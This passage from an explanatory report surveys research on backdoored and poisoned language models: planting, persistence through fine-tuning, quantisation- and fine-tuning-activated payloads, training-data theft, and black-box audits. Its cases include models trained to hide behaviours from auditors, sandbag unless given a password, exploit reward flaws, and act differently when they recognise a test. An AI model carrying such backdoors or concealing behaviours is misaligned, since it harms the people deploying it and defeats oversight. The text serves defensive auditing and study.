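Many people read *Sleeper Agents* as evidence about a different danger, that a model might learn by itself to deceive its trainers. They argue that if a model picked up an unwanted goal and behaved well in training only to protect that goal, safety training might not remove it. For this purpose the backdoored model is a "model organism", a model that researchers have given a flaw in order to study that flaw.

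The experiment supports this reading much less strongly than it supports the worry about attackers. Matsuoka notes that it doesn't show deployed models becoming deceptive spontaneously. The scratchpads add little evidence, because the models had learned from examples to reason that way. If reasoning about deceiving the trainers protected the backdoor, the distilled models should also have kept it longer in the replication, but they lost it sooner.

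How researchers plant a flaw can also affect the results. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* warns that planting a behaviour may damage the rest of the model, which would make the model a poor proxy for a naturally flawed one. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found that how easily researchers can detect a planted behaviour depends strongly on the training method. Auditors also use fine-tuning, for example to get a model to admit what it is hiding, but Basani, Tan and Li warn that this may erase the planted deception it is supposed to measure. The auditor would then think fine-tuning had revealed the truth when it had only changed the model.

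None of this matters much to someone worried about a deliberate attacker, because in that case the planted backdoor is the real thing.

### Poison that survives the whole pipeline

In the experiments so far, the attacker had the finished model. Hu and colleagues tested an attacker who can only add documents to the pretraining data and has no control over later steps. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. One trigger was a company's name in a file path, and the other was a string of rare characters in a ticket, chat message or similar text accompanying the task.

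Each model then went through three stages of clean training to become a command-line agent. The first was supervised fine-tuning on roughly 150,000 examples. The second was preference training, which teaches a model which of two answers people prefer, on about 9,400 safety-related pairs. The third was reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks. The table shows attack success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs, for a single attempt and for at least one success in 32 attempts.

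| Model and stage | Company name, 32 attempts | Company name, one attempt | Rare string, 32 attempts | Rare string, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, after pretraining | 30.2 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 4B, after supervised fine-tuning | 92.0 | 48.7 | 13.1 | 2.2 |
| 4B, after preference training | 91.3 | 48.3 | 13.8 | 2.3 |
| 4B, after reinforcement learning | 92.7 | 50.9 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 1.7B, after reinforcement learning | 51.9 | 10.9 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
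| 0.6B, after reinforcement learning | 13.1 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.1 |

Clean supervised fine-tuning made the backdoor much stronger. The pretrained model rarely produced the payload in the test because it couldn't take part in a conversation or issue commands. Fine-tuning taught it those skills, which allowed the backdoor from pretraining to take effect. An audit of the pretrained model would therefore have badly underestimated the risk, and the two later training stages barely reduced it.

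The rare string was far less effective. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance of producing the payload, 32 attempts per prompt would produce it at least once on about 44% of prompts. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the payload appeared repeatedly on a few prompts and hardly ever on the rest. A tester looking for such a backdoor should therefore try many different prompts before repeating any.

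Average success rose with model size for both triggers, but results varied widely between runs. With the company name as the trigger, the 1.7B model's final success rate over 32 attempts ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but results from three small model sizes can't establish that.

Benchmark scores did not distinguish the poisoned models from the clean one. After pretraining, the poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% on five standard tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After reinforcement learning, the poisoned models also chose the right command about as often as the clean one.

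The form of the poisoned data made a large difference. Documents that stated the link between trigger and payload in ordinary prose produced the 92.7% result, while imitation conversations that demonstrated the link produced only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that training on clean conversations overwrites a learned response pattern more easily than something the model has learned as a fact. A filter that looks for suspicious chat transcripts would therefore miss the prose documents, which are more dangerous.

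The attack's weak point is the number of poisoned documents it uses. A poison rate of 0.1% here means about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times the 250 that were enough to make models produce gibberish. At the success rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments under web articles, an attacker would have to post on about 380 million pages to place that many. The run with only 2,500 documents had 1.4% success, but it used the rare string, and Hu and colleagues didn't test the company name with so few documents.

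### Backdoors designed to last

Some attacks are designed to survive later training. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) describe P-Trojan, which chooses a trigger so that training on clean and poisoned examples changes the model in similar directions. They measure persistence as the attack success rate after later training divided by the rate before it. They planted the backdoor in three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, using the task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They then fine-tuned the models on clean reviews, followed by programming and mathematics problems with some clean reviews mixed in.

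P-Trojan's persistence was between 99% and 100% in all three models. After training on the clean reviews alone, a simpler backdoor with a rare-token trigger had 0% persistence in the 1.5B model and under 5% in the Llama model, but 70% in the smallest model.

When the researchers left the reviews out of the second round, P-Trojan's success rate on the 1.5B model fell to 67%, and accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from about 94% after the first round to 81%. Mixing old data into new training is a common way to keep a model from forgetting skills, and here it also preserved the backdoor. Freezing part of the model also kept the backdoor's success rate at 100%, but the model then solved only 9.8% of the programming problems, compared with about 46% without freezing.

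In *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report a backdoor in larger models that got past all seven defences they tried, including further safety training.

### Backdoors that fade

Many simpler backdoors fade with further training. *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023) describes one in GPT-Neo, an older open model with 2.7 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on a collection of books cut the backdoor's success rate from 97% to 6%, matching the original model's rate. Fine-tuning on general web text cut it to 13%, and on Wikipedia articles only to 37%.

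Li and colleagues reran many published attacks and defences under the same conditions on newer models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. In one test, they trained each model that had the long-quotation backdoor on 50 examples of refusing harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the models answered afterwards.

| Model | Without trigger, before | Without trigger, after | With trigger, before | With trigger, after |
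|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B, chat version | 0 | 0 | 56 | 6 |
| Qwen 4B | 0 | 0 | 64 | 72 |
| Llama 3B, chat version | 0 | 0 | 82 | 88 |
| Llama 3B | 10 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| Llama 1B | 78 | 70 | 84 | 86 |

The training nearly removed the backdoor from one of the five models. Llama 3B stopped refusing anything, the opposite of the intended effect. The small increases in the other models mean little, because the test had only 50 prompts and a rise from 82% to 88% is a difference of three prompts. The training also used only 50 examples, which is too few to test thorough safety training.

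Several older attacks in the survey failed instead because the backdoor never took hold properly, so their results don't show whether later training would have removed it. A method that plants a backdoor by editing weights had worked almost perfectly on GPT-2, an early language model, but its success rate on the newer models was between 0% and 40% immediately after the edit. A method for poisoning agents succeeded 90% of the time on Llama 1B but 0% on Qwen 4B, with the same share of poisoned examples.

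The survey also paired attacks with defences meant for a different stage of training. One defence, Antidote, prunes parameters that seem to contribute to harmful answers. Antidote cut the quotation backdoor's success rate from 84% to 44% on the Llama 3B chat model. On the plain Llama 3B, it raised the success rate from 64% to 98%, and the model answered 88% of harmful requests without the trigger, up from 4%.

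Safe LoRA, which adjusts an adapter's changes to fit the difference between a base model and its safety-trained version, had a milder effect. It lowered the backdoor's success rate on four of the five models, by 8 to 26 percentage points. On the Qwen chat model, the starting rate was 56% in the refusal test but only 4% and 8% in these two tests, so small differences between the methods mean little.

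Removal also depends on where the attacker puts the backdoor. Safe LoRA lowered the backdoor's success by at most four points when it was in an adapter for layers other than those that mainly carry the safety training. Another backdoor was in the token embeddings, the table that turns each token into a vector. Neither defence changes that table, and Safe LoRA fully removed the backdoor in only one of six tests. A detector based on changes in refusals did no better against the quotation backdoor. Even on the one model where it picked up a signal, it caught 2% of triggered inputs with its threshold set to flag 5% of clean ones.

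Results for models that handle both images and text are similarly mixed. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), clean fine-tuning left five of six backdoors with success rates above 83% on an image-captioning task. On another model, it cut one backdoor's success rate to 0.2%, but the clean performance score fell from 83.6 to 8.7.

### What governs persistence

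Whether further training removes a backdoor probably depends most on how much the new data overlap with the trigger. In the two-parameter example, two training steps on the leasing company's contracts did more to remove the backdoor than 385 steps on other contracts. Overlap is also the likely reason that training on clean speech removed Whisper's voice backdoor.

More training usually weakens a backdoor, but not steadily. Zhan and colleagues found that attack success rose and fell during fine-tuning, and that extra training on the same data never quite eliminated it. The learning rate can matter more than the number of steps. In the *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* replication, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate, but took more than ten times as many steps at a third of that rate.

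How well a backdoor survives further training also depends on its initial strength, which the attack success rate measures poorly. Souly and colleagues mixed poison into the training data in different ways and got almost perfect attack success each time, yet the backdoors faded at different speeds during continued training on clean text. Longer training by the attacker generally made backdoors more durable in the Llama replication, but in the GPT-Neo experiment it made no difference to how many clean steps were needed to remove them.

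Training an adapter changes fewer parameters than full fine-tuning and tends to leave more of a backdoor in place, as it did in image models. In the Llama replication, full fine-tuning worked better than an adapter on the 8B model whose backdoor was hardest to remove, but neither was enough to remove it. When Li and colleagues trained small add-ons on clean data for backdoored copies of RoBERTa, an older language model, the backdoors still worked 99.7% to 100% of the time.

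Model size has no consistent effect. Backdoors lasted better in larger models in *Sleeper Agents* and in the pretraining experiment. But Zhan and colleagues found that ordinary backdoors lasted best in their middle-sized model, and Cui and colleagues found that the simple backdoor they tested lasted best in their smallest model.

### How to test a training pipeline

A buyer can't measure how well an unknown backdoor persists without its trigger, but it can measure what the planned training does to known ones. The law firm could take a trusted copy of the original model and plant a few harmless backdoors, such as one that adds an odd closing sentence whenever an invented client is a party. It would then run its normal fine-tuning on this test copy and on a clean control.

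The firm should test for the payload before training, at regular intervals during it and after every stage, since backdoors can fade and return. A thousand different triggered prompts are better than 100 prompts with ten attempts each. If none of the thousand produces the payload, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the true rate for prompts of that kind. The firm should also try near misses of the trigger, to see whether training has only narrowed the trigger condition. It should then train the test copy briefly in a different style and test again, because the pirate experiments show that a backdoor can return after its payload rate has fallen to 0%.

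If the harmless backdoors survive, the firm knows that its fine-tuning doesn't clean a model. If they disappear, it knows only that the training removes backdoors of that kind, and others may survive. Zhan and colleagues' strengthened backdoor in a 7B model still had a 74% success rate after the same fine-tuning that cut the ordinary one to 20%.

The firm can also choose its training data to cover likely triggers. It could include correct summaries for every major client and counterparty, with a wide range of dates in the system prompt. The firm can guess company names, but this method won't help against a trigger that nobody would think to include, such as a string of rare characters.

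## Backdoors that stay inactive until the model is fine-tuned or compressed

The backdoors described so far already work in the file that the buyer downloads, so an auditor who guesses the trigger will see the payload. An attacker can also publish a file that is harmless even when given the trigger. The payload appears only after the buyer changes the parameters, for example by fine-tuning the model or compressing it to fit a smaller machine. If the law firm tests its summariser thoroughly, then fine-tunes it on its own contracts and compresses it to run on office computers, those tests will not have covered the model it deploys.

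Let θ be the parameters that the firm tested and U the change it makes to them afterwards. The model with parameters θ behaves normally on every input, but the model with parameters U(θ) produces the payload. Some attacks require only the change U, while others also require a trigger in the input.

### Fine-tuning as the trigger

*Watch Your Steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, ETH Zurich, 2026) describes an attack of this kind called FAB, short for "finetuning-activated adversarial behaviors". During training, the attacker repeatedly fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model for a short time on general-purpose data and checks how the copy behaves. The attacker then adjusts the original so that it stays harmless while its fine-tuned copies misbehave. Because the attacker can't predict exactly how a buyer's fine-tuning will change the parameters, they also train the model so that copies with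 random noise added misbehave.

The researchers planted three behaviours: mentioning a certain brand, answering harmful requests, and refusing harmless requests with an excuse. They then fine-tuned the models as a buyer would, for 2,000 steps on ordinary public datasets. The table shows how often each behaviour appeared, in per cent.

| Behaviour and model | Before fine-tuning | After general instructions | After programming | After mathematics | After medical questions |
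|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising, Llama 1B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 11.3 | 27.5 | 48.3 |
| Advertising, Phi-2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 47.2 | 65.3 | 43.8 |
| Harmful answers, Llama 3B | 3.1 | 55.5 | 89.9 | 94.7 | 92.1 |
| Harmful answers, clean Llama 3B | 4.4 | 11.0 | 42.7 | 24.2 | 22.5 |
| Needless refusals, Phi-2 | 4.6 | 6.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 | not reported |
| Needless refusals, clean Phi-2 | 2.6 | 5.6 | 0.5 | 6.3 | not reported |

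Clean models mentioned the brand in at most 0.1% of answers. General instruction data didn't activate the advertising, probably because they train the model to give plain answers. The refusals were also hard to activate, since most fine-tuning data train a model to answer. The clean Llama model also became less safe, which is the ordinary drift that Li and colleagues describe in their survey. A buyer who fine-tuned either Llama model on programming and then retested it would find a serious problem, but would need to compare it with the clean one to suspect an attack.

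Before fine-tuning, the advertising version of Phi-2 averaged 53.1% on seven benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean version. Gloaguen and colleagues call the effect small, though a buyer who had the clean version might well notice it. An attacker can also attract users by making the backdoored model better at a particular task. The researchers made a 3B model that scored 48% on a Galician benchmark, compared with 42% for the ordinary version. After fine-tuning, this model mentioned the brand in 7.7% to 92.3% of answers, depending on the dataset.

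FAB depends more on the buyer's choices than the paper's description of it as "remarkably robust" suggests. With the standard settings, fine-tuning the 1B model on medical questions produced the advertising in 43.6% of answers, averaged over five runs. Training an adapter instead of the whole model lowered this to 8.8%, which would still be a problem for most companies. A learning rate one fifth as high gave 4.8%, a doubled one gave 0.6%, and a simpler optimiser gave 0.4%. When the attack did work, it lasted, and the rate was still 31.1% after 10,000 steps. The method needs a lot of computing power, so the researchers tried it only on models with up to 3 billion parameters.

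They also found two ways to expose the behaviour without fine-tuning. Compressing the 1B model's parameters to 4 bits made it mention the brand in 91.8% of answers, although compressing them to 8 bits had no effect. Adding enough random noise to the parameters brought the rate to 99.1%, while half as much noise gave 11.6%. Both methods also worked on a version they had trained without the noise step. An auditor can try either method in minutes, and should also try it on a trusted original for comparison, because strong noise damages any model. However, the researchers tested the methods on only one behaviour in one small model, and they hadn't tried to make the attack resist them.

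### Why rounding can change what a model does

Compressing a model in this way is called quantisation. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. The simplest method rounds each parameter w to the nearest point on a grid with spacing s:

Q(w) = s · round(w/s)

On a grid of 0.1, both 0.26 and 0.34 become 0.3. Two models that differ at full precision can therefore become identical after rounding.

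Suppose the law firm's summariser adds up ten parameters and leaves out the termination penalty if the total is above 2.8. The attacker starts with a malicious version in which each parameter is 0.34, for a total of 3.4, then lowers each to 0.26. The total falls to 2.6 and the summaries become correct. When the firm compresses the model, each parameter becomes 0.3, the total rises to 3.0, and the penalty disappears from the summaries again.

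In a real model, the attacker trains the bad behaviour away while keeping every parameter within the range that rounds to the malicious value. Compressing the model then brings the bad behaviour back, even if the full-precision model passed its tests. A 4-bit format has only 16 levels, so these ranges are often wide, which gives the attacker more room to adjust the parameters.

*Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) described classifier backdoors that quantisation activates. Egashira, Vero and colleagues were the first to demonstrate such backdoors in language models, in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024). One of their models seemed harmless at full precision but inserted advertising once the user had quantised it. In 2025, the same group published an attack on GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) develops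 another attack for the 8-bit format INT8 and the 4-bit formats FP4 and NF4.

Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, tried the method on two translation models with just over a billion parameters each. The payload swapped friend and enemy when the model translated military messages from English into Ukrainian. At full precision, neither model swapped any of the terms. After compression to INT8, one swapped 56.0% of them and the other 83.3%. With NF4, they swapped 82.3% and 85.0% respectively.

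An attacker often doesn't know which format the buyer will choose, and a wrong guess can ruin the attack. In a further test, Dardini and colleagues prepared both models for INT8 and then compressed them to other formats as well. The first model swapped 84.0% of terms in INT8, 46.3% in NF4 and 5.1% in two other 4-bit formats. The second model's rate fell from 86.4% in INT8 to 5.5% in NF4. A clean test in one 4-bit format is therefore weak evidence that the model is clean in another.

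Compression to INT8 also lowered the models' scores on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by about 6 points. INT8 compression normally reduces quality very little, so a drop of that size should make a buyer suspicious. The researchers ran each experiment only once, on artificial messages, and don't know how the attack would work on much larger models.

### An adapter that waits for a compressed base

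In those attacks the attacker supplies the whole model. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, left the base model untouched and put the backdoor in an adapter. Anyone can download the base, so the attacker can compute in advance the rounding errors that each common quantization format will introduce. The attacker then trains the adapter to answer correctly with the unrounded base, but to give a chosen wrong answer to one class of input when those errors are present.

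The adapters performed useful tasks, such as checking whether a message is safe to publish. The table shows the percentage of targeted inputs on which they gave the attacker's answer. The last column covers 4-bit compression tools that the researchers hadn't used to prepare the attack.

| Adapter's job | Full precision | Five formats used in the attack | Other 4-bit tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderating content | 7.3 | 47.7–94.0 | 43.7 |
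| Rating the tone of financial texts | 1.3 | 94.3–100.0 | 40.3–77.8 |
| Choosing which function to call | 0.0 | 88.0–97.6 | 43.8–55.2 |

A content-moderation adapter without a backdoor made the same mistake on 7.3% of these inputs at full precision, so that error rate doesn't reveal the backdoor. The backdoored adapter's parameter changes were also almost the same size as those of the clean one.

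Small differences in deployment had large effects. One compression method uses sample text to adjust its rounding, and changing that text lowered the success rate of the function-choosing adapter from 96.8% to 32.8%. Merging the adapter into the base model before compression, as some users do, lowered its average success rate from 94.4% to 62.6%, though the rate was still 98.4% in one format. An auditor therefore has to match the order of these steps in the deployment as well as the format.

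### A backdoor that steals the fine-tuning data

A model's provider can also use a backdoor to recover the data a customer later uses to fine-tune the model, as Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*. The provider first trains the model to respond to a secret instruction by repeating questions from its training data. At that stage, the model can repeat only the provider's own questions. After the customer fine-tunes it, the same instruction makes it repeat the customer's questions, which in the law firm's case would contain its clients' contracts. The provider needs no more access than any user of the finished service.

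The researchers tested four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 5,000 private examples. Without knowing anything about the data, they recovered up to 76.3% of the questions word for word. They reached 94.9% when they knew the first word of every question and how many questions began with each word. In one comparison on a 7B model, they recovered 39.6% of the questions with the backdoor and under 10% without it.

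The attack requires many requests. The researchers guessed likely first words and asked for 2,000 answers for each one that seemed right, so trying 50 words could take up to 100,000 requests. An operator who looks for thousands of nearly identical prompts might notice the attack.

They tried several defences:

- Asking the model for its training data in different words exposed the backdoor when the secret instruction was ordinary English, but not when it was nonsense.
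- Fine-tuning for longer made the theft easier, because the model memorised more.
- Differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single example leaves much trace, almost stopped the theft. It also cut the model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 14.0% to between 1.2% and 4.6%.
- Adding safety examples, training an adapter instead of the whole model, or compressing the finished model to 8 bits did little to prevent it.

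The paper concludes that none of these is satisfactory, but an experiment in its appendix suggests a simple fix, which is to train the model only on the answers. Some popular training software also trains it to predict the customer's questions, which is how it memorises them. This change reduced the average match between the backdoored model's output and the real questions from 29.8% to 5.2%, compared with 13.4% for a model without the backdoor trained in the usual way. The experiment used only one model, and the study didn't test whether the answers, which a customer has to train on, could be stolen. Even so, the law firm should train only on the answers, whether or not it suspects the provider.

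### Auditing the final version

Auditors should test the exact version that will run, and repeat the audit after every fine-tune, merge or conversion. Dardini and colleagues say that testing the compressed models would have exposed the payload in every one of their experiments, though they knew what to look for. A matching file hash only confirms that the download is the file the publisher released, so it doesn't replace this test. Some software compresses a model while loading it and never saves a compressed file, so auditors must load the model with the same options the live service uses.

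Li, Zhu and colleagues propose comparing the model's answers before and after compression. The auditor sorts test inputs with known answers into groups, such as safe and unsafe messages, and computes for each group

H = (inputs answered correctly before and wrongly after) / (inputs in the group)

The auditor rejects the model if H exceeds a set limit in any group. Overall accuracy can hide such a failure, because it falls by only about 11 points if 54 of 60 answers go wrong in one of eight equal groups. With 60 inputs per group, the method caught 99% to 100% of malicious adapters and wrongly rejected at most 4% of honest ones.

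Those results depend on a payload that affects a large part of some group. The law firm's leasing company is so rare that a random group of 60 contracts would leave it out 89% of the time. Even if the group included it, one wrong summary out of 60 would give an H of only 1.7%, far below the study's limits of 12.5% for content moderation and 50% for the other two jobs. The firm therefore has to write test contracts with the names and dates it worries about and put them in their own groups.

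Repeating the audit mainly takes time rather than money. At 20 seconds per summary, 1,000 contracts take about five and a half hours for each version. A firm that uses one format on its server and another on its laptops has two versions to test. A person who spends three minutes checking each summary needs 50 hours for the first audit. Later audits go faster if software picks out the summaries in which an amount, a date or a penalty has changed. The firm can skip full audits of intermediate versions it never uses, but it should keep the files so it can find out which stage caused a problem. FAB's behaviours appeared within a few hundred fine-tuning steps, so the firm can run its first test early in fine-tuning.

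If the model fails after one of these steps, the firm can apply the same step to a trusted original to see whether the step caused the failure. The firm shouldn't deploy the failed version in either case.

Retesting won't reveal the theft backdoor unless the auditor enters the secret instruction. It can also miss a version of FAB that needs both fine-tuning and a keyword. After fine-tuning, that model advertised the brand in 40.1% to 68.1% of answers to prompts with the keyword, and in at most 0.4% of answers to prompts without it. Before fine-tuning, the keyword had almost no effect, so an auditor who guessed it but tested only the downloaded model would have ruled it out.

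## Auditing a model through its answers alone

In a black-box audit, the auditor can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. Customers are limited to this kind of audit when a vendor hosts the model, or when they have downloaded it but can't analyse its parameters. Benchmarks are black-box tests too, but they average over ordinary questions. An auditor can also use queries to look for the trigger or the payload directly, as with the high-temperature sampling that exposed the SilentCall agents.

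### Ways to question a model

The simplest technique is to ask the model whether it has a hidden behaviour and what triggers it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model one of 14 hidden behaviours. The models often disclosed the behaviour when asked, but did so much less often after the researchers trained them not to, which an attacker could also do.

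In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. If those words begin an admission, the model may supply the details. Some auditors instead open a scratchpad that looks private, where the model might write down plans that it would leave out of an answer to the user. But a clean model may also continue the text by inventing a secret.

The auditor can also have the model write the user's next message. This works well for backdoors because the trigger is often in what the user types. One of the AuditBench behaviours was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and honest feedback to everyone else. When the model wrote user messages, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the auditor a trigger to test. With this tool, an automated auditor identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one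 version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, but it rarely did so by chatting with the model.

Text completion drops the chat format, so the model just continues a document. It may then write things it has learned to hide when answering as an assistant. Prefilling, user-turn writing and text completion all require control over the exact text the model receives. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has that control, but many hosted chat services don't offer it.

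Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, fed a model's output back to it as the next input, up to ten times in a row. They expected the text to drift towards the fine-tuning data and eventually include a trigger. Starting from 20 ordinary prompts, such as a request for a joke, they exposed five of six backdoored models. A backdoor showed up in only 19.2% of the 120 chains, but trying 20 prompts per model made up for that. Repeating the same prompt worked once in 120 tries. The test was fairly easy, because each model's training data covered eleven kinds of attack, which meant many possible triggers, and the payloads were openly malicious strings. Even so, the researchers' keyword search raised two false alarms. The method would not detect a subtle payload such as the law firm's missing penalty clause.

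### Automated auditors

Questioning a model by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly use another model to do it. The best-known tool for this is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025. A person writes a short "seed instruction" describing what to look for. An auditor model then plays the user, sets the system prompt, and invents tools and their results. When one approach fails, it returns to an earlier point in the conversation and tries another. A third model, the judge, scores each transcript for traits such as deception, and people read the worst ones.

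Petri is built to test how a model behaves across many situations, and its standard seeds don't search for triggers. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual, and an attacker could make signs of real use the trigger. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added more realistic seeds and a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. Together, these changes cut the rate at which Claude models said they were being tested by a median of 47.3%. An add-on to the third version, which Anthropic has handed over to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, uses the model's real system prompt and surrounding software.

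Sheshadri and colleagues measured how much each tool helps. Their automated investigator could chat with the model and use at most one other tool, then had ten guesses to identify its hidden behaviour. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. Summaries of Petri transcripts lowered this to 30.9%, partly because the investigator followed Petri's leads instead of exploring. Prefilling, user-turn writing and text completion made no difference when the investigator had to write its own prompts. When a helper model generated many varied prompts, success rose to 51.6–58.0%.

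Most of that gain came from models that had learned their behaviour by reading documents about it. On the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had the strongest training against confessing, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the study doesn't show how often the investigator would report one in a clean model.

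Results also depend on how the auditor is set up. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri to look for coding agents that cheat on impossible tasks. In one pairing of auditor and target, giving the auditor some real code cut the average cheating score from 4.8 to 1.3 on a ten-point scale. In another pairing, giving it transcripts from a related benchmark raised the score from 1.7 to 6.1, and giving it only the benchmark's abstract produced most of that increase. A low Petri score may therefore mean only that the auditor didn't know what to try.

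### What the auditor needs to know in advance

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested how much an auditor's prior knowledge matters. They trained Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favour one politician. When a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help the politician, the model encouraged the user, even towards violence. It was meant to refuse if the user wasn't extreme or supported someone else. Each model encouraged the user in about 70% of 200 new conversations that met the condition. It did so in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user wasn't extreme and at most 1% of those about a different politician.

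The researchers then audited the models as if they knew progressively more about them. They used five fixed techniques: direct questions, prefilled answers, prefilled scratchpads, text completion and user-turn writing. They ran ten prompts per technique, three times each, so every model received 150 attempts at each level of knowledge. The table shows the percentage of attempts that revealed the loyalty.

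| Level | What the auditor knows | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Models can be secretly loyal to someone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the condition that activates the loyalty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the politician's name | 4.7 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| 5 | All of this | 4.7 | 13.3 | 16.7 |

At the fourth level, the best result for any one technique came from asking the 7B model directly, which worked in five of 30 attempts (16.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 34%). Prefilling never worked at this level on any of the three models. Zero successes in 30 attempts with a single technique is still consistent with a true success rate as high as about 11%.

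The scoring was also strict. An answer counted only if it named the politician, the condition and the behaviour, so an auditor might have learned something from answers that scored zero. Strictness was justified because models often make up secrets when asked leading questions. The automated judge flagged 106 answers, but only 71 passed when the researchers checked them by hand.

Petri did no better. In 20 audits per model at each level, it scored the trained models close to the untrained originals through the fourth level. At the fifth level, where the auditor played an extreme supporter of the politician, 40% to 50% of audits of the trained models showed the behaviour when checked by hand. But the untrained 1.5B model gave similar-looking answers in 70% of its audits. An auditor who couldn't compare a trained model with its original could easily have mistaken ordinary weak safety training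 for a loyalty.

Changing the politician gave a better comparison. On the 7B model, the fixed techniques at the fifth level revealed a loyalty in 18% of attempts with the right name and in 4% to 8% with each of four other names. An auditor could in principle try every likely name and condition this way, but 100 names and 20 conditions, with 20 Petri audits for each pairing, would require 40,000 audits.

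Inspecting the training data worked much better. The researchers mixed the poisoned conversations into ordinary ones at three rates. They then took 100 random conversations from each mix and had a small Claude model rate how worrying each one was. The table shows how many of the conversations with the worst rating were poisoned.

| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations with the worst rating | Of these, poisoned |
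|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

The counts are tiny, but one real hit is enough to start an investigation. At the lowest rate, a sample of 100 would contain only about three poisoned conversations. However, conversations that encourage political violence are easy to recognise, and the researchers warn that attackers may be able to disguise their data. Buyers also rarely see the training data.

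The experiment probably makes black-box auditing look slightly worse than it is. The loyalty appeared less often under Petri than in the researchers' own test conversations, even when the auditor knew everything, so the planted behaviour was unusually narrow. An attacker who wanted the loyalty to work on real users would need it to activate more widely, which would also give auditors more chances to see it.

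### Is black-box access enough?

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), four teams investigated a model that Marks and colleagues had secretly trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three teams discovered this objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query it. Because only one team was limited to queries, the experiment can't separate the effect of access from that of skill or luck. Lamerton and Roger report that direct questioning never worked under realistic conditions, whereas tools that read the model's internal activity could recover the objective.

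More access doesn't guarantee success either. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute in which two of five models deliberately did badly on tests unless the prompt contained a password. The auditors could question the models and read some of their internal activity, but they classified only one of the five correctly. They flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two that were underperforming. After they were also allowed to train the models, they classified two correctly.

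Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditing a model through queries alone is limited in principle. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and a backdoor is the kind of failure those guesses miss. Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about the remaining inputs. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them. An auditor who has the parameters can compute which changes to an input push the model towards a bad output, search the model's internal activity, or fine-tune the model to see what behaviour emerges. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data and documentation, which would have helped with the secret loyalty.

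The first of two main replies is that any audit has to start with black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the same training data or code can produce very different models, so only access to the finished model provides evidence about the one people will use. Queries also protect trade secrets, work the same way on every kind of model and let auditors test situations that haven't arisen yet. But the paper's claim that the results are sure to reflect how a system behaves in practice is wrong for backdoors, because the trigger may appear only once the system is in use.

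The second reply is that better access helps only if the tools that use it are good. In AuditBench, the best black-box tools did better than tools that read or changed the model's internal activity, one of which cut the investigator's success from 35.5% to 22.3%. This doesn't refute Casper and colleagues, because someone with the parameters can also use the black-box tools, but it means that an auditor with a small budget may learn more from a large set of varied prompts than from a first attempt at interpreting the model's internals.

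Casper and colleagues are right that black-box tests can't guarantee a model has no backdoor, since even the rule of three bounds the backdoor's rate only on inputs like the ones tested. But a single reproducible payload is enough to prove that a backdoor exists, and black-box tests can also show which part of the input triggers it.

### Holding the task fixed and changing the setting

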